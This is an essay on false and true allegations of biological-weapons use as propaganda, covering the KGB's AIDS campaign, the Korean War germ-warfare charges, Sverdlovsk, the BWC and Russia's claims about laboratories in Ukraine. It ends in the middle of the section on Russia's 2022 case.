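# False weapons-hazard allegations as propaganda, and what they do to trust in real warnings

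## What makes an allegation about a weapons hazard propaganda?

A weapons-hazard allegation is a public claim that another state or body has made, used, released or lost control of something that could kill many people. Governments made such claims during the Cold War and still make them, often about germs. Some were lies and others were accurate, so even after a dispute ends, people who have heard false alarms must decide what to do about the next one, which may be real.

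In a September 1985 telegram, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the KGB (the Soviet security service) told its Bulgarian counterpart that it was working to convince people abroad that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments. The story was false. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, passed to humans from other primates in Africa.

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American agencies blamed spores from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed that the Americans were right by tracing most of the victims to a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

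A newspaper reader in 1987 had little basis for telling these two charges apart. In both, one superpower said the other's military had accidentally let a germ escape (the KGB claimed that AIDS came from an experiment that "spun out of control"). Each time, the accuser stood to gain and the accused denied the charge.

### Truth and motive

When people call an allegation propaganda, they may mean that it is false or that the accuser is making it for advantage. The accuser's motive does not prove the allegation false, though it is easy to assume that it does. Moscow may want to embarrass Washington and still say something true about it. Propaganda is material that someone puts out to move opinion towards their own ends, and true material often does that very well. Disinformation is a narrower term for false information that someone spreads knowing it is false.

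So there are two questions to ask about any allegation. Is it true? And why is the accuser making it? An accuser is sincere if they believe the charge and want someone to deal with the hazard, and opportunistic if they make it for what it will do to a rival. Most real accusers are probably a bit of both. A rough test is whether what they say follows the evidence or follows their interests. The answers combine in four ways:

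- False and opportunistic: the KGB spread its AIDS story to damage the United States.
- False and sincere: in Kosovo in 2000, some authorities feared that someone had deliberately spread tularemia, a bacterial disease of rodents and hares, and they were wrong.
- True and opportunistic: in 1949 the Soviet Union, largely for diplomatic reasons, tried Japanese soldiers for germ warfare that Japan really had waged.
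- True and sincere: the scientists who traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax to the military laboratory reported what they found, though some of them had earlier thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

The fear of a deliberate release in Kosovo was reasonable. Public health records going back to 1946 showed no tularemia there, a war had just ended, and governments worry about the bacterium as a weapon. Reintjes, Dedushaj and colleagues (2002), in *Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo*, confirmed 327 cases in 21 of the 29 municipalities. They compared 46 affected households with 76 unaffected neighbouring ones and found that infection was associated with rodent droppings in food stores and large numbers of field mice outside the house. The mice had multiplied while refugees were away, and the refugees had returned to unharvested crops and damaged wells. In this account, officials had voiced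 a worry but had not accused any particular state. If they had, the accusation would have been false and harmful, but it would not have been disinformation.

Sincerity is easiest to see when people change their minds. Four of the scientists behind the 1994 Sverdlovsk paper met Soviet physicians in the United States in 1988 and came away thinking that the Soviet explanation for the city's anthrax outbreak, contaminated meat, was plausible but needed more evidence. Their team went to the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed families, read grave markers, checked the wind records and concluded that the explanation was wrong.

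The 1949 Khabarovsk trial is hard to classify. A Soviet military tribunal in the Far Eastern city tried twelve men of the Japanese army, most of whom had worked for Unit 731. The unit had bred plague and other germs and experimented on prisoners in occupied Manchuria. In *Soviet War Crimes Policy in the Far East*, Polunina (2014) concludes that justice for the victims was not among the trial's main aims. Moscow wanted to limit American influence in the region and build good relations with the new People's Republic of China, whose people had suffered most from the programme. The West ignored the findings and dismissed the trial as communist propaganda.

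That was a largely fair description of the motive, but the crimes were real. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review of a century of treaties on such weapons, gives an estimate of 3,000 prisoner deaths at the unit's main site. It puts the toll of Japanese germ warfare across Asia between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of people, mostly civilians.

Moscow timed its charge for its own advantage, but that had no bearing on whether the prisoners had died. According to Polunina, Soviet interrogators knew for certain about the experiments by early 1946, yet the Soviet prosecutors at the Allied war crimes tribunal in Tokyo seemed reluctant to raise them. She attributes this to Moscow's hope of trading with the Americans for the research data. The Americans had secretly given the unit's leaders immunity in exchange for the same data, so they had their own reason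 to dismiss the Khabarovsk trial, and this probably influenced the Western response.

A political motive does not show that a claim is false, because a government that wants to hurt its rival will want to do so whether or not the rival is guilty. A true charge often works better, since it is harder to refute. But the motive does remove the accusation's value as testimony. If the accuser would have said the same thing either way, the accusation should leave the listener's belief roughly unchanged, not push them towards believing the opposite. They still have to examine the documents, the bodies and the weather records. A possible exception is that a state may withhold a true charge because keeping the secret is more useful than exposing the rival, as Tokyo illustrates. States would then make true charges somewhat less often than guilt alone would predict. That is a reason to examine the evidence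 more closely, but it cannot settle a particular case.

An allegation usually contains several statements, and a false one can include many that are true. The KGB's telegram mixed facts with lies. The KGB's story was that the virus came from Fort Detrick in Maryland, which really had been the centre of the American germ-weapons programme from 1943. Confirming the small facts is therefore weaker evidence for the central claim than it seems.

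The same claim can also be sincere from one person and opportunistic from another. The historian Douglas Selvage, interviewed in the MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, points out that in 1983 some gay Americans had already accused their own government of making the virus, partly out of anger at decades of discrimination and a slow official response to the epidemic. The KGB picked up the idea and added the claim that the virus was made at Fort Detrick.

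### Hiding the accuser

If listeners discount a charge because of who makes it, the accuser can hide being the source. The Soviets called this sort of work active measures, which were covert operations meant to influence opinion and policy abroad. Boghardt (2009), in *Operation INFEKTION*, notes that Western intelligence services mostly gathered information, while those of the Soviet bloc emphasized deception much more. A KGB charge sounds like independent testimony only if its source is hidden, as when an Indian newspaper attributes it to an unnamed American scientist.

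The current, more general term is "influence operation", which means a coordinated effort, often using fake accounts or hidden funding, to shape opinion while concealing who is behind it. Concealment is the defining feature, so an operation that makes only true statements still counts, even though it deceives people only about the source. Exposing an operation discredits the people behind it, but their claims still need checking.

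### Why germs invite accusation

Unlike a missile's wreckage, sick people do not prove that there was an attack, because a natural outbreak would also make people sick. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* (Koch, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) reviews the signs investigators use to identify an attack and gives natural counterexamples to nearly all of them. One sign is a germ appearing where it has never been seen before, but the largest Ebola outbreak struck a part of Africa that experts had thought free of the disease. Another is an outbreak with several starting points at once, which suggests several releases, but the 2017 plague in Madagascar and the tularemia outbreak in Kosovo also began this way.

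The signs can also miss a real attack. The Rajneesh sect, which contaminated restaurants in the United States, used a common kind of salmonella. Koch and colleagues add that researchers based the checklists on known outbreaks and attacks, and that nobody has yet shown they work on new ones. An honest investigator can therefore stay unsure for a long time, which gives anyone who claims to be certain a chance to persuade people first.

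Laboratories are also hard to judge from the outside. Dual-use research serves health or industry but could also help someone make a weapon, and much of microbiology fits that description. Making an anthrax vaccine requires handling anthrax, and officials at the Sverdlovsk facility later said they had been working on an improved vaccine in 1979. Unit 731's official name referred to epidemic prevention and water purification, and the unit did some real water purification as cover. Britain's programme began as a defensive one in 1936 and became more offensive after war broke out. In each case, an outsider would have had to learn what the staff intended, which an inventory of the equipment would not reliably have shown.

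*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* observes that some states admitted to germ-weapons programmes only after ending them, and that this secrecy leads to endless speculation. Because guilty governments have also denied having such programmes, a denial is weak evidence that an allegation is false.

The American Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, which secures weapons materials and pathogens in former Soviet and other states, is an example of this ambiguity. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how the United States started it in 1991, when the Soviet arsenal was spread across new and fragile countries. The programme dealt first with nuclear weapons and soon with chemical and biological ones. It also tried to keep weapons scientists who had lost their incomes from selling what they knew.

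Since the late 1990s, a Pentagon agency has handled American military funds for foreign laboratories that hold dangerous germs, some of them in countries bordering Russia. The purpose is to make those germs safer. Describing the funding without its purpose comes close to an accusation. Russia knew the purpose well, because in 1994 it joined the United States, the EU and Japan in founding a science centre in Moscow that gave former weapons experts civilian work. Russia announced its withdrawal from the centre in 2010.

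### The treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, is supposed to deal with such suspicions. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), counts 189 states as parties. In Article I they promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. In Article X they promise to help each other to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Whether the treaty encourages or forbids keeping a freezer of bacteria can thus depend on what the bacteria are for.

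The BWC has no inspectors to investigate an allegation, and it leaves an accuser two procedures. Article V commits the parties to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. As UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) explains, they agreed in 1986 that any party may request a consultative meeting, and in 1991 that the formal meeting should take place within 60 days of the request. States can also consult in private, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk, with limited success. In both kinds of consultation, nobody is responsible for judging whether the allegation is true.

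Article VI goes further by allowing a state that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, with all possible evidence, and ask it to investigate. Every party has promised to cooperate with such an investigation. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and Russia, can veto a decision. Russia invoked both articles against the United States and Ukraine in 2022, which led to a meeting and a vote but no investigation.

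As a result, neither an innocent state nor an accuser who is right has an accepted way to prove its case.

### Four losses of trust

People who say that false allegations destroy trust often don't specify whose trust they mean, or trust in what. They could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Listeners may lose trust in the accuser. Selvage argued in 2020 that baseless charges make people in third countries less willing to listen to charges that have substance. His example was the Trump administration's claim that the Covid-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. He thought China had partly succeeded in lumping this claim together with well-founded criticism of its early handling of the outbreak and calling it all "China-bashing". The virus's origin is still disputed, so the claim is not a clear example of a false charge, but Selvage's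 argument depends only on the accuser having spoken without good evidence. His argument is a historian's judgement and is not based on measurement.

People who believe a false allegation may lose trust in the accused, which is generally what the accuser wants. East Germany's security service, which helped the KGB with the AIDS story, wrote that it wanted to "strengthen anti-American sentiments in the world". A false allegation can also harm bystanders. Selvage cites studies in which people who believe conspiracy theories about the origin of HIV are less likely to practise safe sex, get tested or take effective medicine, apparently because they reason that doctors who lie about where a virus came from may also lie about how to treat it. These findings are associations, and someone who already distrusted doctors, perhaps with good cause, would be more likely both to believe the story and to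 skip the test, so we cannot tell from the studies how much of the harm the story caused.

Accusations that a treaty meeting has to hear but cannot resolve may also lead governments to stop regarding it as a place to take real ones. Zanders thinks the events of 2022 exposed serious inadequacies in the BWC's complaints procedure. But a weak procedure does not necessarily mean that governments have lost trust in it, and they might keep using a forum they think poorly of because they have no other.

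Finally, people may lose trust in that kind of warning, whoever makes it. This would be the most damaging of the four because it would hurt accusers who had never lied. A careful government with good evidence of a germ leak would be ignored because people had come to assume that such reports were propaganda. It is also the hardest to demonstrate. The dismissal of the Khabarovsk trial is not enough, because the West had reasons to distrust the Soviet Union in particular. Demonstrating it would take a true warning from a source with a clean record, and some evidence that listeners dismissed it because of someone else's false warnings.

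## How did communist states build the Korean germ-warfare and AIDS stories?

During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union accused the United States of dropping infected insects from aircraft. Thirty years later, the KGB accused the United States of having made the AIDS virus. In Korea the accusers gave dates and places, so they needed insects, germs and witnesses to show visitors. The AIDS story was easier to build because the epidemic was real and its origin was still uncertain, so the KGB only had to supply a culprit.

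### Korea

On 8 May 1951 North Korea's foreign minister, Pak Heon-yeong, cabled the UN Security Council to say that American forces had spread smallpox in his country the previous winter. Few people abroad took notice, and the campaign lapsed that summer. Pak tried again on 22 February 1952, this time claiming that American aircraft were dropping insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, endorsed the charge two days later, and by 8 March he was claiming that 448 American aircraft had taken part in germ raids on north-east China in less than a week. Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, reports that the subject took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage for a month that spring. Millions of people marched in protest, some in Western European capitals.

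Smallpox and typhus had spread through both halves of Korea in the winter of 1950–51, and plague had been present for centuries in Manchuria, which Chinese troops crossed on their way to the war. In the south, the UN command vaccinated millions of people. Leitenberg's *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* puts deaths there from such diseases at no fewer than 15,000 a month before the vaccinations and no more than 70 a month afterwards. War and poor sanitation were enough to explain the epidemics in the north, but villagers there could not have known that.

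The United States asked the Red Cross to investigate, and the World Health Organization offered to help control the epidemics. China and North Korea turned both down. Chinese officials said the visitors would only help Washington learn how well its germs had worked. A real victim might have feared the same thing, so the refusals do not prove a hoax. But because of them, no neutral scientist ever examined the sites.

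The American offer of an impartial inquiry was also partly a propaganda move. *Lessons from the First Time Russia Accused the United States of Biowarfare* (Crane, 2022) describes how John Hickerson of the State Department drafted a Security Council resolution for the inquiry, expecting the Soviet Union to veto it. He had a second resolution ready that would have the Council presume the charges false because the accusers had refused an inquiry. The Soviet Union vetoed both.

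The accusers invited friendlier investigators, the best known of whom were the ten members of an International Scientific Commission. The World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation, set up the commission under Joseph Needham, a British scientist and Marxist who had worked in China during the Second World War and helped investigate Japan's real germ attacks there. The commission toured China and North Korea in the summer of 1952 and endorsed the charges in a 669-page report, using evidence that Chinese officials had collected for it. Its only bacteriologist, the Soviet scientist Nikolay Zhukov-Verezhnikov, had been chief medical expert at the Khabarovsk trial. He therefore knew which devices Japan had used to drop germs, and the commission attributed very similar ones to the Americans. When asked for proof that a plague sample came from an unusual swarm of voles, as his hosts said, Needham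 replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

Confessions by captured American airmen were the other main evidence. Chinese and Soviet media released the first two in May 1952. Leitenberg counts about 25 men who confessed, and Crane counts as many as 38. The men described bombs and briefings in great detail and used phrases such as "warmongers of Wall Street". After their release, they all retracted their confessions, and those who gave statements said their captors had used torture and death threats.

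Some writers still hold that the charges were true. Powell, who argues this in *Biological Warfare in the Korean War*, has a family stake in the question. His father edited a Shanghai magazine that printed the charges, and the United States later prosecuted him for sedition, but the case collapsed. Powell thinks the details the airmen gave were too exact to be invented, and that the airmen recanted because they feared a court martial. He also argues that a hoax would have required thousands of people to keep the secret for decades, and he cites the immunity that the United States gave the scientists of Japan's Unit 731. He concedes that his father, after years of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, never found an American document proving the attacks, but he takes this as a sign that officials had cleaned out the files.

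The Unit 731 deal is the strongest part of the accusers' case because it was real. It shows that American officials wanted data from germ experiments on prisoners and were willing to hide how they got it, which makes the accusation much less absurd than Washington claimed. But it does not show that they had a weapon to use. According to Leitenberg, the United States made no germ munitions between 1945 and the end of 1951. It then produced wheat rust, a crop disease that cannot infect people, and had no agent against humans until the end of 1954, and the accusers never mentioned either agent.

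The confessions and their retractions are both weak evidence, since the men were under pressure when they confessed and, if Powell is right, when they recanted. Such statements proved unreliable where others could check them. Captured ground troops, for example, "admitted" to firing germ-filled artillery shells, which the American army did not have.

The strongest evidence against the charges is a set of twelve Soviet documents that researchers obtained in January 1998, eleven of them from the months after Stalin's death in March 1953. In them, Soviet officials describe how their advisers and North Korean personnel used cholera bacteria from corpses in China to prepare false sites of infection before the investigators came. They also set off explosions nearby to hurry Needham's group along. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that "the accusations against the Americans were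 fictitious."

Critics, including the Chinese army historian Qu Aiguo, have two main objections to the documents. The first is that the texts that surfaced in 1998 were copies a Russian researcher had made in a closed archive. The second is that the officials who wrote the originals were fighting over who would succeed Stalin. Lavrenti Beria, who started the inquiry into the Korean charges, was apparently using it against his rival Nikita Khrushchev. *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis*, a later essay by Powell, calls the documents forgeries.

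Forgery now looks very unlikely. In 2010 a Russian state archive published the full text of a cable from Mao to Stalin that had appeared only as a fragment in the 1998 set. Leitenberg has also obtained official agenda papers showing that the Soviet leadership discussed the affair on 24 April 1953. These papers list memoranda with the same authors and date as two of the copies. The power struggle is a better objection, since Beria would have welcomed evidence of a scandal whether or not it was true.

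That objection does not apply to the short memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's medical service in Korea. He wrote it in 1997, and a Chinese journal published it in 2013, after his death. Wu recalls a telegram of 29 January 1952 that reported insects in the snow around Chinese trenches. His laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on them, and nobody had fallen suspiciously ill. When he told the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, Peng called him an American agent. Wu kept his job and helped to host the investigators. His staff had no plague bacteria to show them, so an assistant made a five-day trip to fetch two tubes from a Chinese city. This was a much smaller deception than the one Powell imagines. Wu was writing 45 years later and got at least one thing wrong (he thought China had retracted the charge), but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that shamed him.

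Wu called the affair a false alarm. Leitenberg thinks this is too kind, and he is probably right. The first report of insects may have been an honest mistake, but once Wu had told Peng that the report was unfounded, those who knew of his findings and kept making the charge were spreading disinformation.

It is still unclear who began the germ-warfare story. The Soviet documents suggest that the Chinese took the lead in 1952 and that a Soviet adviser had helped the North Koreans write their 1951 charge. Leitenberg treats Mao as a party to the fraud, and Wu remembered an early telegram in which the party leadership admitted that there had been no attack but saw a chance to improve hygiene. Some of Mao's messages are hard to reconcile with this. In March 1952 he told Zhou to prepare vaccines for several provinces and asked Stalin for jets to intercept planes that he said were spreading bacteria.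 He may have believed the reports for a time, or he may have been keeping up the story even with Stalin.

The charges also made real germ weapons more likely. The US air force secretary warned that the communists might be using the charges to prepare for a surprise germ attack of their own, and Crane writes that such fears led to a large expansion of the American programme. The Soviet Union dropped the charges in 1953, but China and North Korea have never withdrawn them.

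### Planting the AIDS story

The KGB kept spreading stories about germs. In 1982 *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a KGB-controlled Soviet weekly, claimed that a University of Maryland research centre in Lahore, Pakistan, was breeding mosquitoes to spread disease. As East Carolina University's *“Operation Denver:” AIDS, the Stasi, and The KGB* recounts, the claim was unfounded, but the uproar forced the centre's director to leave the country.

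In mid-July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet funding, printed a front-page letter headlined "AIDS May Invade India". The anonymous writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, said the Pentagon had created AIDS through experiments at Fort Detrick. He added that the Americans were doing similar work in neighbouring Pakistan, which linked the new story to the old one about Lahore and gave Indian readers a reason to worry about a disease few of them had encountered.

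The historian Thomas Rid estimates that the letter was about 80 per cent fact and 20 per cent forgery. Readers could confirm the facts, including Fort Detrick's past work on germ weapons, but they could not check the claim about AIDS.

Printing the letter in India also had advantages. Lewis, in *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies*, notes that Moscow doubted India's loyalty at the time and wanted Indians to distrust the United States. Soviet journalists could later quote the Indian newspaper as an outside source.

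Hardly anyone picked up the letter at first, and the story lay unused for two years. Nobody has found a document showing that the KGB wrote it, and researchers have never had access to the archive of the KGB's foreign intelligence service. Historians infer KGB authorship from the newspaper's Soviet ties and from what the KGB later did with the letter. The inference is a good one, but the first firm proof of a campaign dates from 1985.

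A telegram of 7 September 1985 proves the KGB's role in the AIDS story. In it, the KGB told Bulgarian state security what it wanted people abroad to believe about AIDS and asked for help spreading a set of "theses". It assured the Bulgarians that the press of developing countries, India in particular, had already cited facts that pointed to the Pentagon. Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, the historians who published the telegram through the Wilson Center, identify these facts as the *Patriot* letter, which means the KGB was offering an allied service material from its own outlet as evidence. The KGB worded the claim cautiously, as an honest analyst might have, calling a Pentagon experiment only "the most likely assumption".

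The campaign became public on 30 October 1985, when the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran an article called "Panic in the West" that cited an Indian newspaper, the *Patriot*, as support. The *Patriot* had quoted an American scientist, but all three accounts probably came from the KGB.

### Borrowing an expert

The campaign soon found a more credible witness than an anonymous scientist. Jakob Segal was a retired biologist in East Berlin with a professor's title and a long career. In a study called *AIDS: Its Nature and Origin*, he and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, argued that the virus could not have passed from animals to people by accident, so someone must have made it. They claimed that American military scientists had used new genetic engineering methods to combine two other viruses, one of which infects sheep, and had then tested the result on prisoners, who spread it outside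 after their release.

The Segals' argument fails at its first step, because HIV did come from animals. Even proof that someone had built the virus would not have shown who built it or where, and no finding supported the claim about the prisoners. But the study looked like science, and a journalist without training in virology could not easily judge any of this.

At the end of August 1986, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that belonged to neither Cold War bloc, held its summit in Harare, Zimbabwe. Delegates and reporters found copies of a brochure titled *AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA*, which contained the Segals' study and gave no place of publication. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, later told the Bulgarians that it had helped copy and distribute the brochure.

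The choice of place and title was clever. Western scientists were then arguing that AIDS had begun in Africa. They were right but had little evidence at the time, and many Africans heard the theory as another attempt to blame them for a disease. The Segals offered an alternative with a professor's name on it, which newspapers across Africa and in India reported in the following weeks. In a 1987 telegram, the KGB told the Bulgarians with satisfaction that Segal's writings had found "considerable resonance in African countries".

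### Repetition by people who believed it

In October 1986 the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, became the first large Western news outlet to run a story based on Segal's claims. This helped the KGB more than articles in the Soviet press did, because few people would suspect a British tabloid of working for Moscow. Rid counted more than 40 articles about the allegation worldwide in the first three months of 1987. On 30 March 1987 the American network CBS reported the Soviet accusation on its evening news without asking the US government for a response.

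Lewis counts 80 countries in which media took up the story, and she traces it to Australia. On 1 April 1987 the *Canberra Times* ran a short item attributed to the Soviet news agency TASS, so readers could see where the claim came from. A longer version appeared in May in *Tharunka*, a student newspaper in Sydney, adapted from the left-wing West German daily *taz*. The author named Segal as his source and stressed that the East German government did not share Segal's opinions at all. East German intelligence had by then been promoting those opinions for months, but Australian students received the story as the view of a lone professor whose own government disagreed with him. In 2020 *taz* apologised for spreading fake news.

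As far as anyone knows, the journalists and students who passed the story on were sincere. Unlike a paid agent, who can place one article, a believer repeats the claim without pay to people who trust him and defends it when someone objects. According to Selvage in The MIT Press Reader, the KGB was pleased to see foreign journalists taking up the claim without prompting.

Many of these people had reason to suspect the American government. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched the progress of syphilis in black farm workers near Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them effective treatment, even after penicillin became available. To people who knew about this, a secret experiment with AIDS did not seem far-fetched. Rumours that the government had made the virus were circulating in the United States by 1983, so surveys of belief in them cannot measure how much the KGB added to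 that belief.

Selvage and Nehring suggest that because the KGB added the name Fort Detrick to the AIDS theory, any version that mentions it probably owes something to the KGB, at least indirectly. The KGB also cited American conspiracy theorists, who in turn began to cite texts from its campaign. The organisation of Lyndon LaRouche, a far-right perennial candidate for US president, also claimed that the virus came from Fort Detrick, but blamed Soviet agents who it said had infiltrated American health research. The KGB and LaRouche attacked each other, but apparently each also took material from the other's story.

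Bulgarian and especially Czechoslovak intelligence spread smaller variations of the AIDS story. They distributed leaflets around American military bases and encouraged stories in the local press of NATO countries, claiming that the soldiers were heavily infected and were passing AIDS to people who lived nearby. The aim was narrower, since residents who feared the base might press their government to close it.

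### What historians dispute

Many books, articles and films call the AIDS campaign "Operation Infektion". The name comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former officer in the Stasi's disinformation division whose own office had no direct part in the AIDS work, and Boghardt helped popularize it. Selvage and Nehring searched the Bulgarian and East German files and found no use of the name in connection with AIDS, but they did find that the Stasi had registered the operation as "Denver" on 17 July 1986. Nobody knows why it chose that name. Selvage guesses that an officer either confused Detrick with a more familiar American place name or was thinking of the television series *Dynasty*, which West German television showed as *Denver-Clan*. Because "Denver" was the Stasi's name for its own contribution, it is a slightly loose label for the whole Soviet campaign.

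The size of the Stasi's role is hard to determine because its foreign intelligence branch destroyed about 90 per cent of its files in 1989 and 1990, including the one on Denver. Selvage thinks the Stasi played a central role alongside the KGB. Erhard Geissler and Robert Hunt Sprinkle asked in the title of a 2013 article whether the myth had been a Stasi success. Much of the evidence for a large role consists of Stasi officers telling Bulgarian colleagues how well they had done, and people in that position tend to exaggerate. But the KGB confirmed to the Bulgarians that the East Germans had been helping since 1985, so some involvement is very hard to doubt.

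The disagreement is largely about how Segal came to the subject. Wolfgang Mutz, deputy head of the disinformation division, told the Bulgarians in 1986 that East German intelligence had drawn him into it. Segal always said that he had begun the research on his own in the summer of 1985. Each man had a motive for his account, since Mutz wanted credit and Segal's authority depended on his independence.

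The surviving records do not settle the matter. On 6 September 1985, one day before the KGB's telegram to Bulgaria, a Stasi officer named Dieter van der Sand opened a file on protecting East German scientists in AIDS research and genetics from foreign spies. The file apparently covered the Segals. By the following summer he had listed one or both of them as "contact persons", a category that could include people who did not know they were dealing with the Stasi. The Stasi might have opened the file for its stated purpose, despite the striking date. Other records show that the Stasi advised Segal on his study at least once before the Harare summit, but nobody knows whether he followed the advice.

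Segal defended the theory until he died in 1995, years after the Stasi was dissolved. Most likely, he believed what he wrote and the Stasi helped spread it. If so, only the people who distributed his brochure were dishonest, and a rebuttal that called him a hired liar would have been wrong. It would probably also have persuaded nobody who had met him.

A documentary film that featured the Segals at length raises a similar problem. West German public television showed it three times in 1989, and Britain's Channel Four broadcast an English version in 1990. Stasi officers told their allies that they had secretly paid part of the cost, but the two film-makers firmly deny this and any contact with the Stasi. The officers liked the film enough to urge other services to support its distribution. They may have helped pay for it, or they may have claimed credit for a film that others had made for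 their own reasons.

### How the campaign ended

Historians disagree about how well Washington handled the Korean charges. Crane thinks its direct denials and its tactics at the UN discredited them in most of the non-communist world. Leitenberg thinks Washington missed its chance by never assembling a group of scientists to publish a detailed rebuttal of Needham's report. When Winston Churchill asked his scientific adviser about the charges in 1952, the adviser refuted them, but the British government did not publish his answer.

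The Americans were better organised in the 1980s. In 1981 the government formed the Active Measures Working Group, in which officials from several agencies collected and publicised examples of Soviet disinformation. By 1987 the AIDS story was one of its main subjects, and the State Department published a report on that story alone. Selvage believes that such steady exposure discredited the Soviet press agencies abroad and made the stories damaging to Moscow.

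On 23 October 1987 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and challenged him about the AIDS story. On 30 October the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* printed an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that anyone had made the virus.

The timing suggests that Shultz's challenge had an effect, but Moscow had another reason to stop. AIDS was by then spreading inside the Soviet Union. Soviet doctors needed accurate information about it, and they would have had trouble teaching people how to avoid it while their own newspapers were misleading the public. Only a week passed between the meeting and the article, so the two causes cannot be separated. This case does not establish that exposure alone will end such a campaign, because few accusers face an epidemic of the disease they have been lying about.

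While Soviet newspapers were warning about Fort Detrick, the Soviet Union was secretly running an offensive germ-weapons programme, much larger than the American research, which was officially defensive. The United States had dismantled its offensive programme by the 1970s. Both countries had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so the Soviet government was breaching the treaty by doing the kind of work it accused the United States of doing. Little was publicly known about the Soviet programme at the time. Even the 1989 film, which gave space to critics of the American laboratories, did not mention the Soviet ones.

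The KGB told the Bulgarians that the AIDS story was meant to turn foreign opinion against the United States. It may also have welcomed the distraction from the Soviet programme, but the claim that it invented the story for that purpose is a guess.

The *Izvestiya* article ended the full-scale campaign, though the KGB and the Stasi did not abandon it entirely. They also turned to other stories, including one that rich Americans were having Latin American children kidnapped for their organs. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's role. Grey Dynamics' *Disinformation Campaigns in Russia* attributes the admission to Yevgeny Primakov, then head of the service. The admission is good evidence because it embarrassed the agency that made it, and the telegrams from the Bulgarian archive have since supported it.

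The AIDS story had spread too far to be withdrawn. Thabo Mbeki, president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister found various theories about AIDS on the internet, including the claim that the virus was made at Fort Detrick. They rejected mainstream medical science, and their government was slow to introduce effective drugs. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. The KGB bears only part of the responsibility, because Mbeki drew on several theories and nobody can say what he would have done without the Fort Detrick one.

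Russia's own intelligence service had disowned the AIDS story, so the state could not easily repeat it unchanged, although the French edition of the state outlet Sputnik still cited Segal's theory in 2018. More often, Russian outlets told a similar story about a different germ. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, they promoted the claim that the United States, Britain and South Africa's former apartheid government had engineered the virus to kill black Africans.

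## What did Russia claim about laboratories in Ukraine, and what was true?

For most of the past two decades, Russia's allegations about biological weapons have focused on laboratories rather than on a particular disease. Russia has accused the United States of preparing such weapons in neighbouring countries, first in Georgia and then in Ukraine. The laboratories exist, the United States funded improvements to them, and some hold dangerous germs, but no public evidence shows that anyone in them worked on weapons.

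### What the United States paid for

In August 2005 the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to work together to keep germs and expertise away from anyone who might use them to make weapons. This brought Ukraine into the biological part of the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme. The Department of Defense said in a fact sheet of 11 March 2022 that it had spent about $200 million there since 2005 and had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, all of which Ukraine owns and runs.

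Ukraine's health and agriculture ministries oversaw the 46 sites. *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, a leaflet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge, adds that Ukraine's defence ministry received three mobile laboratories for tracking disease in the armed forces. So Russian officials are right that the US and Ukrainian militaries both took part.

Ukraine had collections of dangerous pathogens before the United States became involved. *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, describes how the Soviet successor states inherited scattered collections, often without knowing how dangerous they were. A decade later, many of the buildings were in disrepair and had lost their experts. The United States built secure central laboratories for such collections in Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. A visitor to one of these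 laboratories would expect to find American equipment alongside germs that could serve as weapons, because the programme was meant to house those germs securely.

The programme was public. CRS points to the American embassy's website, annual budget requests and congressional hearings, and Zanders adds that the United States described such projects in its regular reports to the other parties to the BWC. According to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* of June 2022, Russian officials on the board of the Moscow science centre had approved similar projects in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. The Pentagon had an interest in saying so, but Russia's membership of the centre is documented.

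### Russia's exhibits

Russia set out its case in papers for a September 2022 meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. It said its forces had captured many of the supporting documents in Ukrainian laboratories and that these documents were secret. Zanders found that many had been on public websites for years.

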